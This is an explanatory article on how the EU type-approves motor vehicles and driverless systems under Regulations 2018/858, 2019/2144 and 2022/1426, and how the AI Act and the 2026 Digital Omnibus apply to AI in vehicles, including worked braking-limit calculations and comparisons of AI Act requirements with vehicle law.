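# EU vehicle type-approval, automated driving and the AI Act

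## How the EU approves motor vehicles: the framework laws of 2018 and 2019

Type-approval is the procedure by which a public authority certifies that a type of vehicle, vehicle system or component meets the rules that apply to it. The authority examines the design and has a few representative examples tested, rather than inspecting every car, and the manufacturer must then build every later car to match. In the European Union, a national body issues the certificate, such as the RDW in the Netherlands or the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA) in Germany. The certificate is valid in all 27 member states, so the manufacturer can sell across the Union without further tests, as the European Commission explains in *Technical harmonisation*.

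The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) sets out the approval procedure: who applies to whom, who tests, who can withdraw a certificate, and which other laws a vehicle must meet. It covers cars, vans, buses, lorries and their trailers, while motorcycles and tractors have separate laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), known as the General Safety Regulation, contains most of the safety requirements, from seat belts to automated driving.

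### Why the legislators rewrote the procedure

The EU already had a framework for approving whole vehicles, set out in a 2007 directive. The European Commission reviewed it in 2013 and found that it had largely removed national differences, but that unsafe and non-compliant products still reached the market. The authorities were partly responsible, since member states differed in how they interpreted the requirements and how strictly they applied them, as the European Commission (2016) acknowledged in its proposal for a new law. A manufacturer may choose which country's authority to apply to, so a lax authority in one country is a problem for all the others.

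The diesel emissions scandal made reform urgent. In September 2015 US regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that recognised a laboratory test and cut emissions only while the test lasted. Cars with such "defeat devices" had also been approved in Europe and were on its roads. The Commission sent its proposal to the Council on 28 January 2016, and both Parliament and the Council had settled their negotiating positions by the end of May 2017, according to the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2017). The regulation dates from 30 May 2018 and has applied since 1 September 2020. In its preamble, Parliament and the Council wrote that "recent problems" had shown the need for a "fundamental revision", without mentioning Volkswagen.

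The biggest change is that member states must now also spot-check models already on sale. Previously, according to the VDA, the German car industry's association, authorities mainly tested prototypes before approval. Article 13(5) of the 2018 regulation also bars manufacturers from building in any strategy that alters a vehicle's performance during a test so that it breaks the rules in normal use. This ban on cheating covers more than exhaust emissions, and would also apply to driver-assistance software that met the standard only when it detected a test.

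### From application to registration

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new electric hatchback picks one approval authority, say the RDW, and files a single application with a folder of data, drawings and photographs. A manufacturer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The application includes a declaration that the manufacturer has not applied elsewhere for the same type, and that no other authority has refused or withdrawn approval for it. The manufacturer can choose any authority at first but cannot switch later. If its application is refused, it cannot apply for the same car in another country, even if it renames the type or modifies it slightly.

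The hatchback has to comply with the acts listed in Annex II to the 2018 regulation, a table that shows which laws apply to each subject and category of vehicle. The subjects range from interior fittings to software updates. Far more entries refer to the General Safety Regulation than to any other law, and separate laws cover noise, exhaust emissions and automatic emergency calls. The manufacturer can get approvals for the systems and components one by one and then present the full set, have the whole car assessed at once, or combine the two methods. Types built in small series face lighter requirements. A manufacturer whose new technology conflicts with a listed act can apply for an exemption, which the Commission must authorise.

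A technical service, an organisation designated by the approval authority, runs the tests in its own facilities or supervises them at the manufacturer's. Technical services must not take part in the design, manufacture or supply of the vehicles they assess, and each designation lasts at most five years. As an exception, an accredited in-house service of the manufacturer may test for certain requirements if it forms a separate part of the company. Where a test procedure gives a range of values, the technical service may choose any value within it, so that the manufacturer cannot tune the car to one known setting. For some requirements, a computer simulation can replace the physical test if the manufacturer asks and the authority agrees.

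The most important power for automated driving is probably in Article 25(4), under which the approval authority and the technical service must have whatever access to the vehicle's software and algorithms they consider necessary. They may also demand documents on how the manufacturer developed a system and how it is supposed to work. Access does not guarantee understanding, however, and in the preamble the European Parliament and Council warned that technical progress had raised the risk that technical services would lack the competence to test new technologies.

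If the results are good, the RDW checks that the manufacturer has procedures to keep production in line with the approved type, and then issues the certificate. It makes a copy available to the other national authorities and the Commission through a common electronic system. It must refuse approval if it finds that the hatchback presents a serious risk to safety, even if the car meets every applicable requirement.

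The RDW's certificate covers the type. For each hatchback, the manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity stating that the car matches the approved type and met the rules in force when it left the factory. Since 5 July 2026, the 2018 regulation has required manufacturers to supply this certificate as structured electronic data, and they no longer have to send a paper copy with the car. A buyer in Portugal or Poland can use it to register the car. Member states may not impede the sale or registration of a compliant vehicle unless it exceeds EU limits on size and weight or they use the safeguard procedures for vehicles that turn out to be unsafe or non-compliant.

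### Surveillance and recall

The manufacturer must tell the RDW of any change to the details on file. The RDW then decides whether revised paperwork is enough, whether the approval must be extended, possibly after new tests, or whether the car has changed so much that it needs a new approval. These decisions come up more often when a manufacturer keeps revising a car's software. Annex II includes a UN regulation on software updates. The RDW must also check production at least once every three years, unless a specific act sets another interval.

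A market surveillance authority is responsible for checking cars already on the market. It may belong to the same organisation as the approval authority, but must be managed separately. The European Parliament and Council require at least one test for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered in the country the year before, and never fewer than five. A country with two million registrations must therefore run at least 50 tests. This is a small number for all the vehicles on sale, although authorities must take risk and well-founded complaints into account when they carry out checks. In any country that runs more than five tests, emissions tests must make up at least a fifth of the required minimum, which is understandable after the diesel emissions scandal of 2015. There is no minimum share for tests of driving software. The Commission also runs its own tests, and if it hires a technical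 service for them, it may not use the one that did the original approval test.

If the hatchback's emergency braking proves defective, the manufacturer must immediately repair the fault, withdraw the car from the market or recall it, and inform the RDW. If it fails to act adequately, or if the danger is urgent, any member state can restrict sales or order a recall on its own territory, and must then notify the Commission and the other states. The other states must take similar measures unless someone objects within a month, in which case the Commission decides for the whole Union. Owners pay nothing for the repair. The Commission can fine the manufacturer up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle.

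A national authority that concludes the RDW should not have granted the approval must refuse to recognise it. If the RDW stands by its decision, the Commission rules on whether the refusal is justified. This limits mutual recognition, but the dispute begins only after the RDW has issued the certificate, when cars may already be in showrooms.

### What the General Safety Regulation adds

The General Safety Regulation has applied since 6 July 2022, with dates for particular requirements in its annex. Much of it concerns electronic assistance that every new vehicle must carry. The European Parliament and Council required all motor vehicles to have, among other things:

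- intelligent speed assistance, which lets the driver know that the car is over the limit;
- warnings for drowsy and for distracted drivers;
- detection of people and objects behind a reversing vehicle;
- an event data recorder, which stores data from just before, during and just after a collision and which nobody can switch off.

Cars and vans also need automatic emergency braking, which is extended to pedestrians and cyclists in a second phase. They must also have a system that steers the vehicle back when it drifts out of its lane and a collision may be imminent. Buses and lorries need emergency braking, lane departure warnings and sensors that detect people close to the front or near side of the vehicle.

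All these systems are designed for a human driver who stays in charge. The driver can override the emergency braking and exceed the speed that the speed assistance indicates. Article 3 defines two other categories for vehicles that drive themselves. An automated vehicle can move "autonomously for certain periods of time without continuous driver supervision", but a driver still has to be ready to intervene. A fully automated vehicle is "designed and constructed to move autonomously without any driver supervision". The distinction depends on what the design requires of a person in the vehicle, regardless of how advanced the software is or whether it uses machine learning.

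Article 11 sets out what both kinds must have on top of the ordinary requirements. In its original form it had two paragraphs. In the first, the legislators named six subjects for technical specifications:

- systems that replace the driver's control of signalling, steering, accelerating and braking;
- systems that give the vehicle real-time information about its own state and its surroundings;
- systems that monitor whether the driver is available to take over, which fully automated vehicles do not need;
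- event data recorders for automated vehicles;
- a common format for exchanging data, for instance between lorries of different makes driving in convoy;
- systems that give safety information to other road users.

The second paragraph obliges the Commission to write those specifications to ensure safe operation on public roads. Article 11 contains no performance standard. It does not specify how reliably a car must recognise a cyclist, or whether, and by how much, it must be safer than a human driver. Parliament and the Council left such questions to the Commission. Its power to write the specifications has applied since 5 January 2020, two and a half years before most of the regulation.

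### Who writes the technical rules

Within the Commission, the Directorate-General for Internal Market, Industry, Entrepreneurship and SMEs (DG GROW) drafts the rules. Its drafts become law by one of two routes, and the route determines who can block them.

A delegated act supplements or amends non-essential parts of a law. The Commission has to consult experts from the member states, but they do not vote. Once it has adopted the act, Parliament and the Council have two months to object, or four if either asks for more time, and either can block the act by objecting. They can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) amended Annex II to the 2018 regulation, partly to deal with automated valet parking.

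UN vehicle regulations also enter EU law mainly through delegated acts. Governments negotiate the regulations in Geneva, at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, under a 1958 agreement to which the EU is a party. When the EU has voted for a UN regulation needed for whole-vehicle approval, the Commission adopts a delegated act that makes it compulsory from set dates. An approval under one of the UN regulations in Annex I to the General Safety Regulation counts as an EU type-approval. Annex I includes UN Regulation No 79 on steering equipment, and the Commission updated the listed version by delegated act in June 2025. Many EU requirements for cars therefore originate in a forum that also includes Japan and other non-EU countries.

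An implementing act, by contrast, sets uniform conditions for applying a law. The specifications under Article 11 take this form, as do the Commission's 2022 rules on driverless vehicles, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. Parliament has no veto over implementing acts. Member states vote on the draft in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles (TCMV). The same committee also deals with rules for motorcycles and for the engines of non-road machinery, according to EU Monitor's *Technical Committee* entry. The difference between delegated and implementing acts matters for the AI Act, which later attached one instruction to the delegated power over Annex II and another to the implementing power in Article 11.

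The TCMV follows the EU's general rules for such committees. A draft passes with a qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Rejecting it takes a majority of the same size. If neither side reaches that threshold, the committee has given "no opinion". In many other fields the Commission could then adopt its draft anyway, but Article 13(2) of the General Safety Regulation and Article 83(2) of the 2018 regulation forbid this for vehicles. Abstaining in the TCMV therefore hinders a draft as much as voting against it. After a "no opinion", the Commission can bring back an amended draft or turn to an appeal committee, where the member states are represented at a higher level.

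## 2022: the first EU rules for approving driverless vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the specifications that Article 11 of the General Safety Regulation requires for vehicles that need no driver. It governs approval of the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. An ADS has to work only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of place, weather, time and traffic for which the manufacturer designed it.

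The TCMV voted for the text on 5 July 2022. The Commission adopted it a month later and it took effect on 15 September, according to the UK Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2022). The department wrote the memorandum because the rules also affected Northern Ireland.

### Three permitted uses

The European Commission limited the regulation to three uses:

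- carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, as a robotaxi does in a city;
- "hub-to-hub" journeys on a predefined route with fixed start and end points, such as a lorry's run between two depots;
- automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself in a predefined car park after the driver has got out.

The regulation sets no maximum size for the area, so it could be a whole city, but a car meant to drive itself anywhere could not be approved. Vehicles may be "dual mode", with a driver's seat and a manual mode, but they may switch modes only at a standstill. This excludes private cars whose drivers hand over to the computer at speed on a motorway. The Commission left the systems in those cars, which require a driver to be ready to take over, to UN Regulation No 157 on automated lane keeping. It also postponed the common data format for lorries driving in convoy because standardisation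 work was still going on.

Member states keep the right to regulate the circulation of driverless vehicles and the operational safety of local transport services. An EU-approved shuttle may therefore still need a local permit to run as a bus service. The ADS must obey the traffic rules of each country where it drives, and an annex to the certificate lists the countries and areas where the manufacturer has declared that it complies with those rules.

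The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), has published voluntary guidance on the regulation. Its second addendum covers this division of powers. Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, advise that local authorities may ask an operator to prove that the whole service is safe, but should not duplicate or contradict the EU requirements. If the manufacturer adds a city to the ODD, the approval has to be amended, possibly after further tests.

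### No more than 1,500 a year

Before a vehicle can be sold, the whole vehicle needs approval as well as its ADS. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022) set whole-vehicle requirements for driverless vehicles, but only for small series. It amended the 2018 framework regulation with effect from 6 December 2022. Manufacturers can register at most 1,500 of these vehicles per type per year across the EU, whether they are cars, vans, buses or lorries. This was a concession for buses and heavier lorries, since those with a human driver have a limit of zero and cannot use the EU small-series route.

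The Commission wanted a "progressive but quick introduction of the technology", and in both regulations it said it aimed to adopt requirements for unlimited series by July 2024. An amendment on valet parking followed only in 2026. The Department for Transport concluded in 2022 that the rules would not cover mass-produced vehicles for everyday driving.

### What the system must be able to do

Annex II groups the performance requirements by type of traffic scenario. In nominal scenarios, the ordinary situations within the ODD, the ADS must keep a safe speed and distance, anticipate what pedestrians and cyclists may do, and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and police officers directing traffic. If passengers are standing or not wearing belts, acceleration and braking should normally stay within 2.4 m/s², about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity.

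Critical scenarios are rare or dangerous ones, such as a load that falls onto the road or low sun that dazzles the cameras. The ADS must brake or steer to avoid any reasonably foreseeable collision. If it cannot avoid a risk to someone's life, it must not prioritise people by personal characteristics or put occupants' lives ahead of those of people outside the vehicle.

In failure scenarios, part of the ADS or the vehicle breaks down. The ADS must diagnose its own faults, deal safely with minor ones, and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it can no longer drive. In this manoeuvre, the vehicle warns its passengers and other road users, slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², and stops in the safest place available. It does the same when it reaches the edge of its ODD, for example when snow begins to fall on a shuttle designed for dry weather. Passengers can also request the manoeuvre.

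The vehicle may set off again only after an operator or the ADS's self-checks have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. An operator, on board or in a control room, may not drive the vehicle but can order a stop or confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is stationary.

### How safe is safe enough

The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk". The European Commission defined this as a level of overall risk, to occupants and other road users, that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations". A vehicle as dangerous as a manually driven one would therefore meet this requirement.

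Under this definition alone, a system could offset a new kind of accident by preventing many familiar ones. Annex III makes that harder by also requiring the manufacturer to show, for each safety-relevant scenario, that the ADS does not increase the risk.

The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria. In a footnote to point 7.1.1 of Annex II, the Commission suggested 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. The figure is indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. Test driving alone could hardly confirm such a low rate before approval. A fleet of 1,500 shuttles working twelve hours a day would take about eighteen months to accumulate ten million hours, and one death more or less in that time would be weak evidence of the true rate.

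The JRC's first guidance document, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), discusses this problem at length. It stresses that the footnote gives "merely one example" and that the manufacturer should look for a human-driven service similar to its own. It pairs shuttles with buses, robotaxis with taxis and hub-to-hub vehicles with lorries. The regulation also tells manufacturers to consider, where data exist, how competent and careful drivers perform. Accident statistics do not separate such drivers from the rest, so the guidance suggests that a manufacturer could choose to set a stricter target to compensate.

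Ciuffo and colleagues describe three ways to estimate the remaining risk:

- The manufacturer can simulate many scenarios and weight each one by how often it occurs in real traffic.
- It can take recordings of entire test drives and replay them in simulation with the current software.
- It can break a very rare failure down into more frequent ones and measure those on the road.

To illustrate the last method, suppose that a camera and a radar each miss a pedestrian once in a thousand encounters. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the pedestrian once in a million encounters. This estimate does not hold if a common cause, such as heavy rain, makes both fail at once.

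### A car cuts in front of a shuttle

For some situations the European Commission gave exact limits. Imagine an automated shuttle with standing passengers that travels at 40 km/h. A car doing 20 km/h moves into its lane, 8 metres ahead. The shuttle is closing in at 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second. The time to collision is the distance divided by this relative speed:

8 ÷ 5.56 = 1.44 seconds

Point 1.4.2 of Annex III, Part 1, gives the limit above which the shuttle must avoid the collision. It depends on the relative speed *v*, the braking *β* of which the shuttle is assumed capable, the time *ρ* it needs to start braking, and the time *τ* the brakes need to reach full force:

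limit = *v* ÷ 2*β* + *ρ* + *τ* ÷ 2

For a shuttle with standing passengers and a car cutting in, *β* is 2.4 m/s², *ρ* is 0.1 seconds and *τ* is 0.12 seconds. The limit is then 5.56 ÷ 4.8 + 0.1 + 0.06, or 1.32 seconds. The shuttle has 1.44 seconds, so it must avoid the car.

If the gap were 6 metres, the time to collision would be 1.08 seconds and the shuttle would no longer have to prevent the crash. If every passenger were seated and belted, it would still have to prevent it, because the assumed braking rises to 6 m/s² and the limit falls to 0.71 seconds. The difference between the two limits grows with relative speed. At a relative speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 3.63 seconds with standing passengers and 1.64 seconds without.

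For cyclists and pedestrians, the calculation assumes braking of 6 m/s² even when passengers are standing. This lowers the limit in the example to about 0.6 seconds. The Commission apparently accepted harder braking for standing passengers to protect a cyclist or pedestrian than to protect the occupants of another car.

The time is measured from when the car is more than 30 centimetres into the shuttle's lane. The duty applies in any weather, but only if the car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. If the time is below the limit, the ADS may switch from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity only if the manufacturer can demonstrate that this makes people safer.

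At vehicle speeds up to 60 km/h, the ADS must also avoid hitting a pedestrian crossing in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist crossing in plain view at up to 15 km/h. If an obstacle hides the pedestrian or cyclist, the ADS must reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

### The evidence for approval

Tests can cover only a fraction of the situations a shuttle will meet in traffic, so much of Annex III concerns documentation. The manufacturer has to describe the sensors, the software architecture and the limits of the system. It also has to analyse hazards both from possible accidents back to the design and from the design forward to possible accidents. Confidential material may stay on the manufacturer's premises, but the approval authority can inspect it there. If the ADS uses algorithms that go on learning, the manufacturer must document how it processes the data. This is the regulation's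 only sentence about learning algorithms. The AI Act later set much more extensive requirements for data.

The manufacturer must also pass an audit of its safety management system, meaning its working procedures for designing and testing the ADS, collecting data on incidents and correcting faults once vehicles are in use. Its suppliers need matching arrangements. The certificate for this system lasts at most three years. If it expires or the authority withdraws it, the manufacturer may also lose the vehicle's approval.

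Manufacturers can use simulation for situations that are hard to stage if they first prove that the simulator is credible. They must compare its results with physical measurements, identify which inputs affect the outcome most, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. If the uncertainty is large, they must add a safety margin. The authority checks the documents and may run its own physical tests.

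Simulation cannot replace the physical tests in Part 3, which apply as far as they fit the ODD. On a track, the vehicle must keep its lane for at least five minutes, beside a car and a motorcycle. It must stop for a pedestrian dummy, a fallen bicycle or a blocked lane, but must not brake sharply for a manhole cover. On the road, it must handle junctions, roundabouts, traffic signs and roadworks. Testers also simulate faults in individual units to see how the ADS reacts. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature.

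It is less clear how many of these tests the authority has to attend. Under Part 3 it "shall conduct or shall witness" at least the listed tests. Ciuffo and colleagues read this more loosely in the 2025 addendum, expecting the manufacturer to carry out most of the tests while the authority agrees the parameters and selects which tests to conduct or witness. The authority must do some physical testing but decides how much. It does not have to test compliance with traffic rules in every country of the ODD, as long as the manufacturer supplies evidence for each. The guidance is not binding, and the regulation prevails if the two conflict. Since manufacturers can choose their authority, the looser reading would matter most where an authority is short of staff or expertise.

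Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must report collisions without delay if somebody needs medical assistance, an airbag goes off or the damage exceeds "a certain threshold", which the European Commission did not specify. The manufacturer has one month to report other serious problems that it needs to remedy, such as a vehicle that drove outside its ODD or failed to reach a safe stop. Every year it must also show that the ADS performs on the road as it did in the pre-approval assessment.

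### Eriksson's objection

Magnus Eriksson of Lund University argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026) that this system never settles the risks within the approval procedure. Laboratory inspection cannot fully show how an ADS will behave in open traffic, because some of its behaviour emerges only from encounters with other road users. In his account, regulators responded by narrowing the conditions of use and by testing how the ADS behaves as a whole instead of how its components work. They also relied on road tests and on surveillance after sale. This removes the boundary between testing and deployment, and members of the public become subjects in a continuously extended laboratory.

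In recital 5 of the regulation, the European Commission considered performance requirements and tests alone insufficient because automated driving systems are so complex. It therefore added documentation from the manufacturer to show that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. It also added the safety management system, criteria for judging the safety concept and simulation results, and the reporting of data from vehicles in use. On this view, the reported data supplement a safety case that the authority has already accepted.

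This answers part of the objection. The authority looks at mechanisms when it studies the software architecture, inspects the hazard analysis and has testers simulate faults in single components. But it only spot-checks the manufacturer's reasoning, and no provision specifies how a manufacturer must build or train the software that recognises a cyclist. Eriksson is largely right that behaviour is what counts for that software.

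The Commission allowed approval tests on public roads only if they pose no risk to other road users, and an authority may not approve a vehicle first and look for evidence later. Ordinary cars are also subject to surveillance after sale, including spot checks and recalls. But a manufacturer of driverless vehicles that departs from the suggested scenario parameters must support its own assumptions with monitoring data from vehicles in service. Some of the evidence for its safety case can then come only from traffic, which involves other road users who have not agreed to take part.

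## 2021 to 2026: how the AI Act treats AI in vehicles

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices outright and places its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" AI systems, which must meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, such as those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act classifies software that brakes or steers a car as high-risk, but almost none of the obligations apply to the software's manufacturer, because the legislators left such software to vehicle law and told the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account there.

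### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 text

The exemption dates from the first draft. The European Commission's *COM Proposal 2021-04-21* (2021) applied only Article 84, on the evaluation and review of the Act, to high-risk AI in products under eight transport laws. These were the 2018 framework regulation, the General Safety Regulation, and laws on tractors, motorcycles, railways, ships' equipment, aviation safety and aviation security.

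Annex I of the final Act lists EU product laws, and the legislators put these eight in Section B. Manufacturers of products under Section A, such as medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, in addition to the product law. AI in Section B products is classified as high-risk by the same rules, but the requirements do not apply to it directly.

Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, the product law must require a third party to assess the product before sale. Type-approval appears to meet the second condition, since a public authority decides based on evidence from a technical service. AI that detects pedestrians and triggers emergency braking is therefore high-risk, whether it is in a hatchback or a driverless shuttle.

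Article 2(2) of the AI Act, on scope, then removes most of the consequences of being classed as high-risk. In the 2024 wording, "only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 apply" to high-risk AI in Section B products. Articles 102 to 109 amend the eight transport laws, and Article 112 is the review clause. Article 57, on regulatory sandboxes where companies develop and test new AI under an authority's supervision, applied only to the extent that the sector's own law had integrated the high-risk requirements.

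The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. For AI in vehicles, "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply". The new Article 60a covers testing in real-world conditions. Article 110 lets consumer organisations bring collective actions over breaches of the Act, and Article 111 deals with systems already on the market. A carmaker still does not have to show that its braking software meets Articles 8 to 15, or put it through the AI Act's conformity assessment.

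### Which AI in a car is exempt

The exemption covers only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1). A voice assistant that finds restaurants is not a safety component, so the AI Act applies to it as it would to a chatbot on a phone. For example, people must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI. These transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary by ERTICO, a public-private partnership for intelligent transport.

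The exemption also does not cover AI that is high-risk for another reason. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including emotion recognition. A system that reads a driver's face for signs of anger to choose music could therefore be subject to the full high-risk obligations from 2 December 2027, while the same car's braking software remains exempt.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function if its "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people or property, and the provider determines that purpose. The definition excludes AI used solely for convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation with no bearing on safety, but it always includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

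For cars, this last rule probably matters most. A drowsiness warning qualifies because its purpose is safety. A manufacturer could describe the purpose of an automated driving system as automation or convenience, but the system still qualifies because its failure could kill someone, as does adaptive cruise control for the same reason. A route planner falls outside the definition, while a voice assistant that can switch off the headlights is harder to classify. ERTICO finds that the new wording clearly distinguishes comfort functions from safety-critical controls, which seems optimistic for features that combine the two.

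The narrower definition frees medical-device AI that falls outside it from the high-risk obligations. Its effect on vehicles is unusual because carmakers never had those obligations. Vehicle AI that falls outside the definition instead loses its exemption from the rest of the Act, and the Commission no longer has to consider the high-risk requirements when it regulates that AI.

### The two amendments to vehicle law

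Article 107 of the AI Act added a paragraph to Article 5 of Regulation 2018/858. The paragraph applies when the Commission adopts delegated acts under Article 5(3) to amend Annex II, the table of laws that a vehicle must meet. When such an act concerns AI systems that are safety components, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account".

Article 109 applies the same instruction to implementing acts under Article 11(2) of the General Safety Regulation. Article 11(2) is the legal basis of Regulation 2022/1426 on driverless vehicles, so the Commission must now follow the instruction whenever its amendments to that regulation concern such AI.

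No other rule-making power in the General Safety Regulation has this clause. The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission separate powers over:

- drowsiness and distraction warnings, speed assistance and reversing detection (Article 6(6));
- emergency braking and lane keeping in cars and vans (Article 7(6));
- emergency braking, lane departure warnings and the detection of nearby pedestrians and cyclists for buses and lorries (Article 9(7));
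- the list of compulsory UN regulations (Article 4(3)).

This is a large gap because these systems are compulsory in ordinary new vehicles and many use machine learning to interpret camera images. The power over UN regulations also matters for automated driving. In 2022 the European Commission planned to add UN Regulation No 157, on cars that still need a driver on standby, to that list. Article 11 applies to such cars, but the Commission can also regulate them through Article 4(3), which does not contain the instruction.

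Article 107 fills little of the gap. Suppose the Commission writes new test procedures for emergency braking under Article 7(6) and then updates the emergency braking entry in Annex II to Regulation 2018/858. It must take the high-risk requirements into account in that update, but the test procedures are already in another act by then. It could withhold the reference to those procedures or revise them voluntarily. If it changes the procedures without amending Annex II, Article 107 does not apply. Article 107 has more effect for driverless vehicles, because Annex II itself contains some of their whole-vehicle requirements.

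In 2026 the legislators closed a similar gap in aviation law by adding the instruction to seven more articles of the aviation safety regulation, five on implementing acts and two on delegated acts. In recital 44 of the Omnibus, they called this a "technical correction" needed to ensure that aviation rules fully covered the high-risk requirements. The Omnibus contains no such correction for vehicles.

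Recital 49 of the AI Act offers some support for a wider duty, since it refers to "any relevant delegated or implementing acts" under the transport laws. But a recital explains a law's articles and cannot impose a duty they omit. The correction for aviation suggests the legislators did not think the recital was enough.

### Articles 9 to 15 compared with the driverless rules

Article 8 of the AI Act imposes a general duty to comply with the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The Commission adopted Regulation 2022/1426 almost two years before the AI Act became law, yet the two overlap considerably. The table compares the AI Act with the regulation's performance requirements and its rules on documentation and safety management, as adopted in 2022.

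| AI Act | Main requirement | Counterpart in Regulation 2022/1426 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9: risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Hazard analysis, including foreseeable misuse, and an audited safety management system, all concerned with safety | Partly matched |
| Article 10: data | Use relevant and representative data for training, validation and testing, and check them for bias and gaps | A description of data processing if algorithms go on learning, but no quality standard for training data | Absent |
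| Article 11: technical documentation | Keep a file that demonstrates compliance, with details of training methods and data | A file on architecture, design methods, safety concept and validation, with no specific entry for training data | Partly matched |
| Article 12: records | Log relevant events automatically | Logs of 17 kinds of event, with date, time, position and software version | Matched |
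| Article 13: information for users | Explain what the system can do, its limits and its accuracy | An operating manual on functions, restrictions and failures, with no duty to state accuracy | Partly matched |
| Article 14: human oversight | Enable people to monitor the system, intervene and stop it | Passengers can request a stop, but a human operator is optional | Partly matched |
| Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Perform consistently and resist faults and attacks, including manipulated training data | Collision limits, fault handling and UN cybersecurity rules, with no specific rule on manipulated training data | Partly matched |

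The AI Act and the 2022 regulation differ most clearly on training data. Suppose a manufacturer wants to run a shuttle through a Finnish winter, but its camera system was trained mainly on sunny streets in southern Europe. Under Article 10 of the AI Act, the manufacturer would have to consider whether the data suited the place of use. Under the 2022 regulation, it must show that the shuttle recognises snow and handles the relevant scenarios safely. The European Commission required evidence such as data collection campaigns and accident records only for the assumptions behind test scenarios.

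Gaps in training data tend to show up in unusual situations, which tests may miss. This weakens the argument that results matter more than data, and that the origin of a shuttle's training images hardly matters if the shuttle stops for every cyclist. An approval authority could use its right to development documents to ask about the training data, but the 2022 regulation contains no standard for judging the answer.

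The regulation contains only a few protections for fundamental rights. It bans prioritising people by personal characteristics and requires that data retrieved together with the crash recorder data do not identify the vehicle or its owner. However, if the safety concept includes a remote operator, the vehicle must have cameras that show the operator the passenger compartment. Data protection law applies to those images, but the regulation contains no general duty to assess privacy or discrimination risks.

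Discrimination can also affect safety. The European Commission named wheelchair users among the people an automated driving system must detect, but it did not require manufacturers to check whether the system detects them as reliably as people on foot. A manufacturer might still find a difference when analysing individual scenarios. Article 10 of the AI Act would require a search for such bias.

The Omnibus leaves some doubt about whether vehicle manufacturers may use sensitive personal data to look for bias. Its new Article 4a permits this under strict safeguards, and ERTICO welcomes it as a way for mobility providers to remove bias from transport algorithms. But Article 2(2) of the AI Act, which lists the provisions that apply to high-risk AI in vehicles, does not include Article 4a. On a literal reading, a carmaker therefore could not rely on Article 4a to compare how well its emergency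 braking recognises people of different ethnic origins.

### The argument about duplication

The industry's main argument for separate vehicle rules is that they avoid duplication. ERTICO describes removing overlaps between the AI Act and product safety law as one of the main goals of the Omnibus. Manufacturers of driverless vehicles already face checks before approval and after sale. Having an AI authority check the same event logs and operating manual again would raise costs and probably add little safety.

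The duplication argument is weaker for training data and fundamental rights, where there is little to duplicate. In recital 37 of the Omnibus, the European Union listed bias, unpredictable model behaviour and vulnerability to attack among the risks specific to AI, and said that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them". Manufacturers of Section A products may also build the AI checks into their existing risk and quality management systems. Legislators could have offered carmakers the same arrangement instead of an exemption.

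Vehicle law has a practical advantage because its authorities know how to test braking and steering and can refuse approval. That is a good reason to leave enforcement with the RDW or the KBA, but whether the rules they enforce should include a standard for training data is a separate question.

### How far "taken into account" binds

The word "shall" obliges the Commission to consider the high-risk requirements, and a court could probably annul an act if the Commission had ignored them altogether. The duty is otherwise weak, because Articles 107 and 109 prescribe no result and set no deadline. It arises only when the Commission adopts an act under one of the two powers, so it does not oblige the Commission to propose anything.

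Recital 49 adds that the Commission is to consider the requirements in light of each sector's technical and regulatory features, "without interfering with existing governance", conformity assessment or enforcement. The Commission could therefore add a rule on training data to Regulation 2022/1426 for the existing approval authorities to apply, but it probably could not use the instruction to give an AI authority a role in type-approval.

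Other provisions support a stronger reading. Recital 49 calls the high-risk requirements "mandatory", and recital 27 of the Omnibus states that the sector laws "will, in due course, incorporate" corresponding requirements. The rule on sandboxes in Article 2(2) also presupposes that sector laws can incorporate them. On balance, the Commission seems free to adapt a requirement to vehicles, or to leave it out for a good reason. Leaving out a whole subject, such as training data, without explanation would be hard to reconcile with the instruction.

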